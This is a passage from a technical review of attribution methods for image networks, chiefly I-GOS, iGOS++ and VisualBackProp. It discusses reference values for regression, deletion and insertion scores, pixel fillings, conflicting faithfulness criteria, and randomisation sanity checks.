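| 40% of a | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All of a | −6 | 6 | 10 |
| All of b | 10 | 10 | 6 |
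| Both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With a small area penalty, lowering the output and moving it as far as possible from the original both select all of region a. Matching the baseline selects only 40% of a, because that is enough to bring the output to 0. Any 40% has the same effect, so if a were a lane marking, the map could show an arbitrary stretch of it.

The first and third objectives agree only because of the numbers in this example. If the output is 6a − 10b, all three give different answers. The full image now gives −4. Lowering the output still selects a, which takes it to −10. Moving the output away from −4 now selects b, which takes it to 6, a distance of 10. Matching the baseline selects 40% of b.

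In the original example, none of them selects b, although b is the reason the output is 4 rather than 10. Integrated gradients would score a at 10 and b at −6, which add up to 4. An I-GOS mask has no negative values, so a single mask can't show that a and b have opposite effects. Two searches could, if one lowered the output and the other raised it. For 10a − 6b, the first would select a and the second b.

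Running both searches, one to lower the output and one to raise it, would also help when opposite effects cancel, as on a straight road. Suppose the output is 10a − 10b, so that the full image and the baseline both give 0. Lowering the output still selects a, and raising it selects b. A search that tries to match the baseline's output would remove nothing, because the full image already matches it. If the search instead tries to move the output away from its original value, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the current and original outputs. That difference is 0 for the full image and at every point on the path to the baseline, so averaging gradients doesn't help, and only the added noise could start the search.

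### Preserving the output

The closest precedent for such a search is in depth estimation, where a network predicts the distance to every point in a photograph. In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019) tried two objectives. One was to keep as few pixels as possible while leaving the predicted depths close to the original predictions. The other was to remove as few pixels as possible while changing the depths as much as possible, like the third objective above.

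Hu and colleagues report that only the objective of preserving the output gave useful results. One plausible reason is that the other objective rewards any large error, including errors unrelated to how the network normally estimates depth.

Their successful version also finds the mask differently from I-GOS. Optimising a separate mask for each image gave noisy maps, so they trained a second network to produce the masks. In their experiments, Fong and Vedaldi's method worked well on VGG networks but was unstable on newer ones such as ResNets. I-GOS improves on that method's search, so it might do better here, but nobody seems to have tried it.

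On photographs of rooms, the depth network's root mean square error was 0.555 with the whole image, 0.568 with 92% of the pixels and 0.758 with 36%. The network could still estimate depth from about a third of the image, though clearly less well. When Hu and colleagues used an edge map of the image as the mask instead, the estimates were worse, so the learned masks were not simply marking edges. On road scenes, the masks marked a guard rail but not a white line on the road, and they always marked the area around the vanishing point.

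This success may not carry over to a network with a single output. A mask is unlikely to preserve all the thousands of values in a depth map by accident, but it could much more easily preserve one steering angle that way. In the example with 10a − 6b, keeping only 40% of a and none of b gives an output of 4, the same as the full image. SEAMS also looks for a small region that preserves the output, so it would have the same problem with a single number.

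### Reference values and units

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that users should choose a reference value when they ask why a network predicted a number. A regression network has no natural reference value like a classifier's boundary between "cat" and "not a cat", so the question "why is the price 1,200 dollars?" is incomplete until the user adds one, such as "and not the usual 1,000".

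They illustrate this with an auction where two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Both bidders share responsibility for the price about equally if it is measured from 0. If it is measured from the seller's minimum of 1,000, only the first bidder contributes, because the second bidder's 900 would not have bought the item.

They also recommend keeping the units of the prediction. If a network predicts an age of 50 and the reference is 40, the pixel scores should add up to 10 years. This requires a method whose scores sum to the difference in output, such as integrated gradients. The values in an I-GOS mask have no units, but a developer could report the effect of removing the region selected by the finished mask in years, for example that it lowered the predicted age by 12 years.

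Letzgus and colleagues tested reference values on a network that predicts age from photographs of faces. They used LRP and rewrote the last layers so that the network output the difference between the predicted age and the reference. For a 96-year-old, almost the whole face contributed when the reference was 10 years, but the map mainly marked the area around the eyes when it was 80. For a baby wearing a hat, the hat became more important as the reference rose, perhaps because it resembled white hair.

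These are only three faces, but the researchers also tested the approach on five small datasets where they could compute Shapley values as a standard. Rewriting the layers gave an error more than 22% lower than rescaling the original scores. Close references were also more informative than distant ones. VisualBackProp can't use either finding, because changing the reference affects only the layers it doesn't use.

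I-GOS takes its reference from the baseline image, which is a less direct choice. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much this choice can matter. They trained a small network on climate simulations to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, with natural variation filtered out. For the 2022 map it predicted 15.4°C, which they explained relative to four baselines:

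| Baseline | Its output | Difference to explain | Regions that contributed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Tropics, subtropics and mid-latitudes |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and the same two oceans |

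Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice between these two methods. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest the maps may have been so similar because the network was small and the task nearly linear, so the two methods could differ more on a large image network.

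With a blurred baseline, I-GOS explains why the output differs from the network's prediction for the blurred image. Anyone using I-GOS for regression should at least report that prediction. Choosing a particular reference value is harder, because many different images can produce the same output. Letzgus and colleagues discuss this problem for methods such as integrated gradients. One of their remedies, which would suit I-GOS well, is to replace the output f with max(0, f − r), where r is the chosen reference value.

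This gives the search a floor again. For a predicted age of 70 and a reference of 40, I-GOS would look for the smallest region whose removal lowers the prediction to 40, with no reward for going lower. The baseline image would have to give an age of 40 or less, because otherwise removing everything would not reach the floor. For 10a − 6b with a reference of 0, the solution is again to remove 40% of a, so the clipped objective has a clear meaning but still gives no information about b.

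Scoring a finished map also requires a reference. Hama and colleagues draw a straight line from the original output to the baseline's output and measure the area between it and the curve of actual outputs. If the effects of the inputs add up, a random order gives an average area of zero, which makes the results easier to interpret. They tested this measure on tables of house prices and particle physics data, not images. Kernel SHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, did best overall, and integrated gradients were nearly as good and much faster.

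### A test with known answers

In most regression problems, nobody knows the correct explanation. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoided this by using Lorenz-63, a simple chaotic system with known equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the three values 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The equations determine how a small change in x, y or z grows or shrinks over that time, so the researchers could calculate reference explanations without the network. They then compared seven attribution methods with these references.

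The methods fell into three groups: plain gradients, contribution scores with a built-in reference (such as LRP), and contribution scores with a reference the user chooses (integrated gradients and Shapley values). Except for one version of LRP, the sizes of each method's scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the benchmark for its own group. The correlation with another group's benchmark was only 0.19 to 0.33. A method that is accurate for one question can therefore be misleading for another.

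The groups differed most clearly when Higgs and colleagues took the signs of the scores into account. Scores from plain gradients and from the LRP group were almost uncorrelated when the signs were kept, but had a correlation of up to 0.35 when they were discarded. The LRP version that did not fit its group passes on only positive contributions. This suits explaining why a network chose the class "cat", but distorts the balance between effects that raise a predicted number and effects that lower it. Letzgus and colleagues used the same rule in the convolutional layers of their age network.

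The explanations also agreed least with the equations where the forecasts were most accurate. In the stable parts of the system, errors don't grow quickly, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong relationships. The same could apply to steering on a straight road, where a network can be accurate by always predicting an angle near 0, so a small error there would be weak evidence that it uses the lane markings.

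The benchmark did not include I-GOS or VisualBackProp, and its three-input network is very different from one that processes images. The benchmark's results on signs are still relevant because neither VisualBackProp's maps nor I-GOS's masks have signs.

### Boxes and planned paths

Many vision networks predict several numbers at once. An object detector, for example, gives each object a class and a box with four coordinates, one for each side. In *ODSmoothGrad*, Gwon and Howell computed a separate gradient map for each coordinate and one for the class, averaging each map over 20 noisy copies of the image. They tested this on the detectors RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

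To check the maps, they divided each object's outline into thirds. The map for the left side of the box should fall mostly on the left third, and so on. They report a significant overlap with the expected thirds, though the overlap was low for some objects. This supports the idea that one object needs a different map for each number.

However, the check measures only how plausible a map looks. A detector might locate the left side of a dog partly from the sofa behind it, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower. Gwon and Howell did not remove the highlighted pixels to see whether that side of the box moved. An I-GOS search could test this directly by using a coordinate as its output. Lowering and raising the left coordinate would need separate searches, since lowering it moves that side of the box outwards and raising it moves that side inwards.

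Newer driving systems predict a whole path instead of a single angle. *TuringPAI* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, describes a model that runs in the car and plans a path from seven cameras 12 times a second. To explain such a plan with I-GOS, a developer would first have to reduce it to one number, such as the car's sideways position after two seconds. Higgs and colleagues warn that combining several outputs into one can hide effects visible in the separate outputs. For example, an average over the whole path could cancel a swerve to the left followed by one to the right.

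VisualBackProp would not need this choice, but it could cover only part of the model. TuringPAI's convolutional layers summarise small areas of each image, and a transformer then relates these areas to one another. A VisualBackProp map would cover only the convolutional layers and leave out the transformer.

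## What do deletion and insertion scores measure?

The main evidence for I-GOS and iGOS++ is their deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better). Khorram and colleagues used ResNet50 to compare six methods on 5,000 random photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for testing image classifiers. In the table, "Mask" is Fong and Vedaldi's original method, and a dash means there is no score at that resolution.

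| Method | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 7 × 7 | Insertion, 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.0907 | 0.2921 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.1196 | 0.5637 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | 0.1675 | 0.6521 |
| Mask | 0.0468 | 0.4962 | 0.2259 | 0.6003 |
| I-GOS | 0.0420 | 0.5846 | 0.1607 | 0.6632 |
| iGOS++ | 0.0328 | 0.7261 | 0.1810 | 0.7332 |

At full resolution, the three methods that search for a mask have by far the best deletion scores. I-GOS is slightly ahead of Mask on deletion and leads RISE by only 0.021 on insertion. The gap between I-GOS and iGOS++ is large only on insertion. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain that gap, because the standard deviations Khorram and colleagues report for iGOS++ are below 0.001.

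At a resolution of 7 by 7, iGOS++ has a worse deletion score than both I-GOS and Grad-CAM, although Khorram and colleagues describe it as superior at all resolutions. I-GOS scores only slightly better than Grad-CAM, which is much faster. Anyone who needs only a coarse map therefore gains little by using I-GOS instead of Grad-CAM.

Scores for maps of different resolutions are not comparable. Qi and colleagues removed pixels in units of the map's own cells, so each step at 7 by 7 removes a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Deleting scattered pixels disrupts a prediction more easily than deleting patches, while inserting patches restores it more easily. The I-GOS deletion score is almost four times as high at 7 by 7 as at full resolution, but this doesn't mean the coarse map is four times worse.

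VisualBackProp is missing from the table. Bojarski and colleagues published it two years before Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two scores, and none of the 2026 comparisons in this section includes it. Both scores would be easy to compute for a classifier, since they need only a ranking of the pixels.

### Why not the pointing game?

Both Oregon State papers argue against the older pointing game, which checks only whether a map's highest pixel falls on the object. Their main reason is that networks sometimes rely on the background. Khorram and colleagues add that the game requires the map to find the object even when the network has misclassified the image, so a map that correctly marks what misled the network would count as a miss.

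I-GOS also scores lower than RISE in this game. Qi and colleagues tested it with the classifier VGG16 on 2,000 images from each of two collections, MS COCO and PASCAL VOC 2007. RISE scored 50.7% on COCO and 87.3% on VOC. The best I-GOS scores were 49.6% and 85.8%, each at a different mask resolution. The Mask method scored 43.2% and 79.5%.

The objection to the pointing game is sound, although Qi and colleagues benefit from rejecting a test that their method loses. The loss is also small. With 2,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about one percentage point, which is roughly the gap on COCO. Qi and colleagues also copied the RISE figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method. They suggest that RISE does well at pointing but produces maps that are too diffuse. The pointing game can't detect this because it uses only the highest pixel.

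### Scoring a method on its own objective

I-GOS minimises nearly the same quantity that the deletion score measures, so evaluating it with that score is partly circular. Evaluating iGOS++ with the insertion score, where it gained most, is partly circular for the same reason. RISE and integrated gradients optimise neither score.

Optimising the deletion and insertion curves is the right approach if a faithful map is defined as one that does well on them. If the curves are only a proxy, a method can improve its score without explaining the network any better, as adversarial masks do with deletion. In that case, results on a score the method does not optimise are more convincing. I-GOS has one such result. It beats Mask on insertion by 0.088 at full resolution, although neither method optimises insertion. The table has no such result for iGOS++, which optimises both scores.

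Two methods from 2026 optimise the deletion and insertion curves directly. This is difficult because both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A small change to the map usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sorting step with a soft version that spreads each region over several ranks, and used it to train AHA, a network that draws maps for a vision transformer. The training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score, estimated from 16 points on each curve. AHA learned by ranking the cells of a coarse grid, because training on single pixels could have taught it to exploit fine patterns that disrupt the transformer. I-GOS uses coarse masks for the same reason.

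On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, AHA scored 0.1381 on deletion and 0.6112 on insertion, averaged over black, grey and blurred fillings. Three further optimisation steps on each test image improved the scores to 0.1215 and 0.6485. The strongest competing method, TIS, which removes sets of image patches and records the effect, scored 0.1420 and 0.6381.

Schinagl and colleagues also darkened each image according to its map and measured the class probability, which AHA does not optimise directly. The probability fell by 12.5% on average with the refined AHA maps and by 11.2% with TIS. It rose for 42.3% of images with AHA and 45.6% with TIS. TIS was slightly better on both measures, which suggests that part of AHA's lead comes from fitting the test. But AHA had the smaller drop on a second transformer.

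Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, reach the same goal by sampling. For each training image, they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels and fill in the rest. Their network, Ra-NEM, learns to rank pixels so that the classifier still gives its original class a high probability. Averaged over all values of k, this probability is the area under the insertion curve.

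In a test of 1,000 images on four classifiers, scored by insertion minus deletion, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, RISE 0.422 and integrated gradients 0.374. Ra-NEM was best on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Although Ra-NEM is trained on this score, it isn't guaranteed the best score on new images, because it predicts each map in a single pass instead of searching for it. This single pass takes only 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

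The size of Ra-NEM's lead also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. On ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, Ra-NEM beat RISE by 0.199 with zeros and by 0.063 with a blur. Ra-NEM's training used both replacements and it led with each, so its ranking above RISE is more reliable than the size of its lead.

AHA optimised these curves directly six months before Møller and colleagues, who say they know of no earlier method that did so. Schinagl and colleagues cite an even older method that optimises them separately for each image.

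### Unfamiliar images

Masked photographs are unlike a network's training data, so the predicted probability may fall because the mask removed evidence or simply because the image is unusual.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tests how much this matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. The researchers split 1,022 scans into training, validation and test sets, with 116 for testing, and compared seven attribution methods. They removed parts of each scan in four ways. Three of them replaced patches with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves a patch out of the transformer's calculations altogether, so nothing has to take its place. These are some of the deletion scores:

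| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order did almost as well as the best method, but with attention masking the two best methods beat the random order by 0.176. The maps were the same in both tests, so the difference comes from how the patches were hidden. The researchers propose that extreme values create artefacts far outside the training data, which would disrupt the prediction wherever they appear.

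They also conclude that the choice of filling changes which method ranks first. The evidence for this is weaker, because the confidence intervals for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout overlap in every column. The results show more clearly that a bad filling can hide real differences between methods. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and a stronger one might behave differently.

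Attention masking isn't an option for networks like ResNet50. A convolutional layer needs a value at every position, so some filling is unavoidable.

In the MRI study, the researchers argue that methods that produce a separate map for each class should be compared separately from methods that produce one map for all classes. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, so that the result no longer depended on a chosen class, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. VisualBackProp doesn't use a chosen class either, so comparing it directly with I-GOS, which does, would partly measure the benefit of knowing the class.

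### Fillings, steps and scores from different papers

The filling also makes it risky to compare scores across papers. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) ran RISE on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and got an insertion score of 0.736. Khorram and colleagues report 0.564 for RISE on the same type of network. That gap is larger than the one between I-GOS and iGOS++. The two teams used different photographs, but the filling probably matters more, since Khorram and colleagues chose a heavier blur than the original RISE experiments. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that RISE beats iGOS++ because RISE scored 0.736 in one paper and iGOS++ scored 0.726 in the other.

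The score also depends on how many pixels are removed at each step. Danese and colleagues remove 1% at a time from ordinary photographs but use much smaller first steps for very large images. An image 8,192 pixels on each side has about 67 million pixels, so 1% is about 670,000. A tumour of 80 by 80 pixels has only 6,400. With steps of 1%, a map could rank more than 600,000 irrelevant pixels above the tumour and still get the same score as one that ranked the tumour first.

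### Retraining and imputation

ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, addresses the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network on altered ones. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then measures the new network's accuracy. Because this network has learned from images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. According to the summary in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods scored close to random rankings.

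The test takes a lot of computation. Each method needs a new network for every fraction of pixels removed, so comparing five methods at five fractions means training 25 networks. Each method also has to produce a map for every training image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million of them, and at the original speed of six seconds per map, I-GOS would take roughly 90 days on one graphics card.

Retraining also means that ROAR measures how much information about the class the marked pixels contain that the rest of the image does not, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose the original network recognises impalas only by their heads, and a map correctly marks the heads. If a new network trained on impalas without heads learns to use the legs, its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a poor score.

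The shape of the removed region can also carry information. If a map outlines birds perfectly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole in every picture of a bird. A new network trained on these pictures can learn to recognise the hole, and the map then scores badly because its outline was accurate. The risk is smaller without retraining, but a network may still respond to a clear silhouette.

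ROAD (Remove and Debias), from 2022, addresses both the outline left by removed pixels and the computation needed for retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This process, called imputation, blurs the outline and keeps the image closer to the training data, so the network doesn't need to be retrained.

However, the result depends on how good the filling is. A large hole becomes a smooth patch, which may be unlike the images the network was trained on. Filling a hole from neighbouring pixels can also restore some of the evidence. If a disease discolours a whole leaf, for example, a small hole is filled with the same discolouration, so removing the region appears to have little effect.

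### When random removal wins

A study of plant diseases shows how confusing the scores can be in practice. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small convolutional network to sort photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants into 12 healthy and diseased classes. It was right 99.5% of the time. They then scored two kinds of map on 200 test images:

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
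|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.225 | 0.902 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |

For both methods, removing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the prediction more slowly than removing pixels at random, so their deletion scores were worse than those of a random ordering. Their insertion scores were slightly better than random.

Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture and the signs of disease are spread across it, so cutting out one compact region leaves plenty of evidence. They conclude that insertion is the more informative score for such images. This is plausible, but they chose between the scores after seeing the results, and the maps' advantage on insertion is at most 0.03.

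A further explanation is that the deletion test probably used a harsher filling than the blur in the insertion test. A picture with a random 30% of its pixels removed is the same kind of picture as one with a random 70% restored, so a random order should score about the same on both tests if they use the same filling. In the breast MRI study, which used attention masking for both tests, the random order scored 0.512 and 0.505. The scores of 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion are too far apart for the two tests to have used the same filling.

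Random deletion would then have scattered specks over the whole leaf, and this network classifies speckled images poorly. In a separate test, added noise cut its accuracy to 67% at the third of five strengths and to 20% at the strongest, while blurring left accuracy above 90% at the first four strengths. Random deletion may have scored better because it made the images noisy, whereas a compact hole left most of the leaf clean.

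The same thing happens with everyday photographs. Danese and colleagues included a random ranking when they scored 13 attribution methods. On VGG16, the random ranking had a deletion score of 0.090, better than 11 of the 13 methods, including RISE at 0.115. On ResNet-50, it was better than four. The Oregon State comparisons of deletion scores don't include a random ranking.

### Criteria that disagree

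Even if removed pixels were filled in perfectly, different definitions of faithfulness could favour different explanations. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three definitions and show that any two of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The first two, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, correspond respectively to the sufficient and necessary evidence that iGOS++ searches for. The third, infidelity, measures how badly the values in a map predict the change in output when the input changes.

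Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations even when neither explanation is wrong about the network. Suppose a photograph contains two birds, and the network recognises a bird only when the head and body of the same bird are visible. One explanation selects the whole left bird, and another selects the two heads. Sufficiency favours the whole bird, because showing only the left bird keeps the prediction, while showing only the heads destroys it. Comprehensiveness favours the heads, because removing both heads destroys the prediction, while removing the left bird leaves the right one for the network to recognise.

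Insertion and deletion repeat these two tests for regions of every size, so their results can conflict in the same way. Infidelity is unsuitable for an I-GOS mask because the mask's values are not estimates of how much the output would change.

Even for a single curve, there may be no ranking that is best at every step. Møller and colleagues point out that such a ranking exists only if the best set of k + 1 pixels always contains the best set of k. Suppose region A alone gives a probability of 0.6, B or C alone gives 0.3, A with either of them gives 0.7, and B with C gives 1. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best at both steps.

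Shanklin and colleagues think "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that an evaluator should justify them by the purpose of the explanation. The evaluator must choose which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The standard deletion score, for instance, gives the removal of the last tenth of an image as much weight as the removal of the first tenth, though a user may look only at the brightest areas of the heatmap. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% (0.110 against 0.117).

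A developer could use this approach to choose a test. They would need a sufficiency test to find out whether a printed letter on an X-ray is enough to trigger a diagnosis, and a removal test to find out whether the network would still make the diagnosis without the letter. For a steering angle, the developer would also have to decide which changes in the output count as evidence for an explanation.

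### How current methods score

The comparison by Danese and colleagues, from November 2026, is among the most recent on ordinary photographs. Their method, WaFR, hides random sets of patches and uses regression to estimate the effect of each patch. PartitionSHAP estimates how much each region contributes by dividing the image into smaller and smaller parts. The centre map is a control that gives every photograph the same bright spot in the middle.

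| Ranking | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Centre map | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.115 | 0.675 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.051 | 0.659 |
| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.640 |

RISE, published in 2018, still has the highest insertion score of the 13 methods on both networks. The newer methods have improved mainly on deletion, where their scores are about half of RISE's.

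The centre map uses neither the photograph nor the network, yet on ResNet-50 its insertion score is better than those of two of the 13 methods and far better than that of the random order. This is probably because people usually put the subject in the middle of a picture. Part of any method's insertion score may therefore come from favouring the centre, so a fair test should include both the centre map and a random order as controls.

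iGOS++ is still in use as a baseline. Gu and colleagues include it in their 2026 tests on ResNet-101 and on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It also appears in the comparisons with EAGLE and SEAMS. Danese, Møller and Schinagl and their colleagues include neither I-GOS nor iGOS++, and where researchers do include one of the two, it is usually iGOS++. Nobody in this group has therefore compared iGOS++ directly with WaFR, Ra-NEM or AHA, and the published scores can't settle which is better, because they come from different images, networks and fillings.

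## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

The centre map did well on insertion without using the network at all. An attribution method can have a similar fault that is harder to notice. Its maps may follow the objects in a photograph because they depend only on the photograph, and not on what the network has learned. A randomisation test checks for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

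### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this weight test and a companion test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They started at the output of a trained network and randomised one more layer at a time until no learned weights remained, comparing each new map with the original. This took 17 steps for the classifier Inception v3, which they randomised in blocks of layers. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained.

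In the companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of those images right. The network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If a method gives the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one, the method can't be explaining how images relate to labels. For example, a map of a CT scan explains nothing about the diagnosis if it stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

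Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient, setting negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU, which gives much cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because each pixel's score is multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline, whatever the gradient is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*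 (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients on Inception as soon as the last layer was randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. The detected edges closely resembled several of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. The edges also tended to fall on parts of the object that seemed relevant to the class, so a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation.

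Convolution itself may partly explain why the maps trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. Inside a uniform area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different positions are active, so the gradient changes. Even a plain gradient map can therefore trace edges in such a network.

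### What a blank map proves

Khorram and colleagues report that iGOS++ passes the weight test, but they give only an argument, with no maps or measurements. They say that randomising even one layer brings the class score close to zero. There is then almost no score to explain, so the search leaves the mask at its starting value of 1 and returns a blank map. The method passes because this map differs from the original.

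The argument follows from the iGOS++ objective if the probability of the class is below 0.001 for every masked version of the image. The four score terms can then change the objective by less than 0.004, and almost any mask would add more than that in penalties.

However, a method whose maps contain no information about which regions the network used could pass in the same way. For example, a program could draw an edge map whenever the network's confidence is above 0.5 and a blank image otherwise. Randomising the network would make its maps go blank too. The pass therefore shows only that iGOS++ responds to the size of the score, which was already clear from its formula.

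The premise is also doubtful for some networks. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues randomised individual layers of a ResNet-34 and compared the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated, because the network's shortcuts bypass the randomised layer. In such a network, the class score may survive when one layer is randomised, so the iGOS++ map need not be blank.

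A more informative test would be to explain whichever class the randomised network now prefers, as long as its confidence is high enough for the search to work. The test should also show the maps from intermediate stages, when only some layers are random. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) shows these stages for another method that alters the image, using the classifier VGG19. As more layers became random, the highlighted area spread from the relevant objects to other objects and textured regions, and eventually almost disappeared.

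The label test suits iGOS++ better, because a network that has memorised random labels can still be confident, so the search has a score to work with. Khorram and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained it on the true labels until it reached 100% accuracy, and again on random labels. In the examples they show, the two sets of maps look clearly different. They don't report a similarity score, so it is hard to say how large or consistent the difference is.

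They found stronger evidence by slightly altering ImageNet pictures so that VGG19 predicted "Persian cat". The iGOS++ maps changed as well, and Qi and colleagues found the same with I-GOS. An edge detector would have given nearly identical maps for the original and altered pictures, so neither method merely traces the image. This still doesn't show that the maps mark the right regions.

### VisualBackProp with random weights

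Nobody appears to have published a randomisation test of VisualBackProp, so the following is deduced from the algorithm. Randomising the fully connected layers can't change the map, because the method doesn't use them. In NetSVF, the first three steps of the weight test would make the steering angle meaningless but leave every pixel of the map unchanged.

Randomising the convolutional layers does change the feature maps, but VisualBackProp averages them, and the average may keep much of its shape. Suppose each filter's weights w are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and there are no biases. For a patch of input values y, the average response over many filters approaches

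$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot y)\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\lVert y\rVert$$

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the patch. The average therefore measures how large the values are, and different sets of random filters give roughly the same result. With 128 filters, as in NetSVF's last convolutional layer, it would typically be within about 13% of the formula.

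For example, a 3 by 3 patch with a brightness of 0.9 has ‖y‖ = 2.7, and one with a brightness of 0.3 has ‖y‖ = 0.9. The brighter patch scores three times as high in a network that has learned nothing. Inside large uniform areas, this ratio carries through to every later layer, and multiplying the layers together increases it.

On a dark road, an untrained network might therefore highlight the pale lane markings, along with the sky. If the program first subtracts the average brightness from the image, the map would highlight areas much lighter or darker than average. In either case, a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

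The maps that Bojarski and colleagues computed at different points in training suggest that training matters. A map from the same network before training would provide a direct comparison and take only one extra run per image.

The result of the label test is harder to predict. For a steering network, one would shuffle the recorded angles among the images and retrain. This would change the convolutional weights as well as the fully connected ones, so the map could change, but one can't tell how much from the algorithm alone.

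### Methods that redraw the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why Guided Backpropagation fails. They began with a random-weight network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. They proved that, with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image.

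A filter responds to a single image patch only if w · y is positive, which means that its weights point partly in the same direction as the patch. Averaging many random filters that respond to the patch cancels out everything except that shared direction, so the average looks like the patch. Guided Backpropagation adds up filters of this kind, because it keeps only active filters with a positive gradient. A plain gradient also includes active filters with a negative gradient, which cancel out those with a positive gradient and leave random noise.

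The number of filters needed depends on their size. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. They extended the result to deeper networks with random weights.

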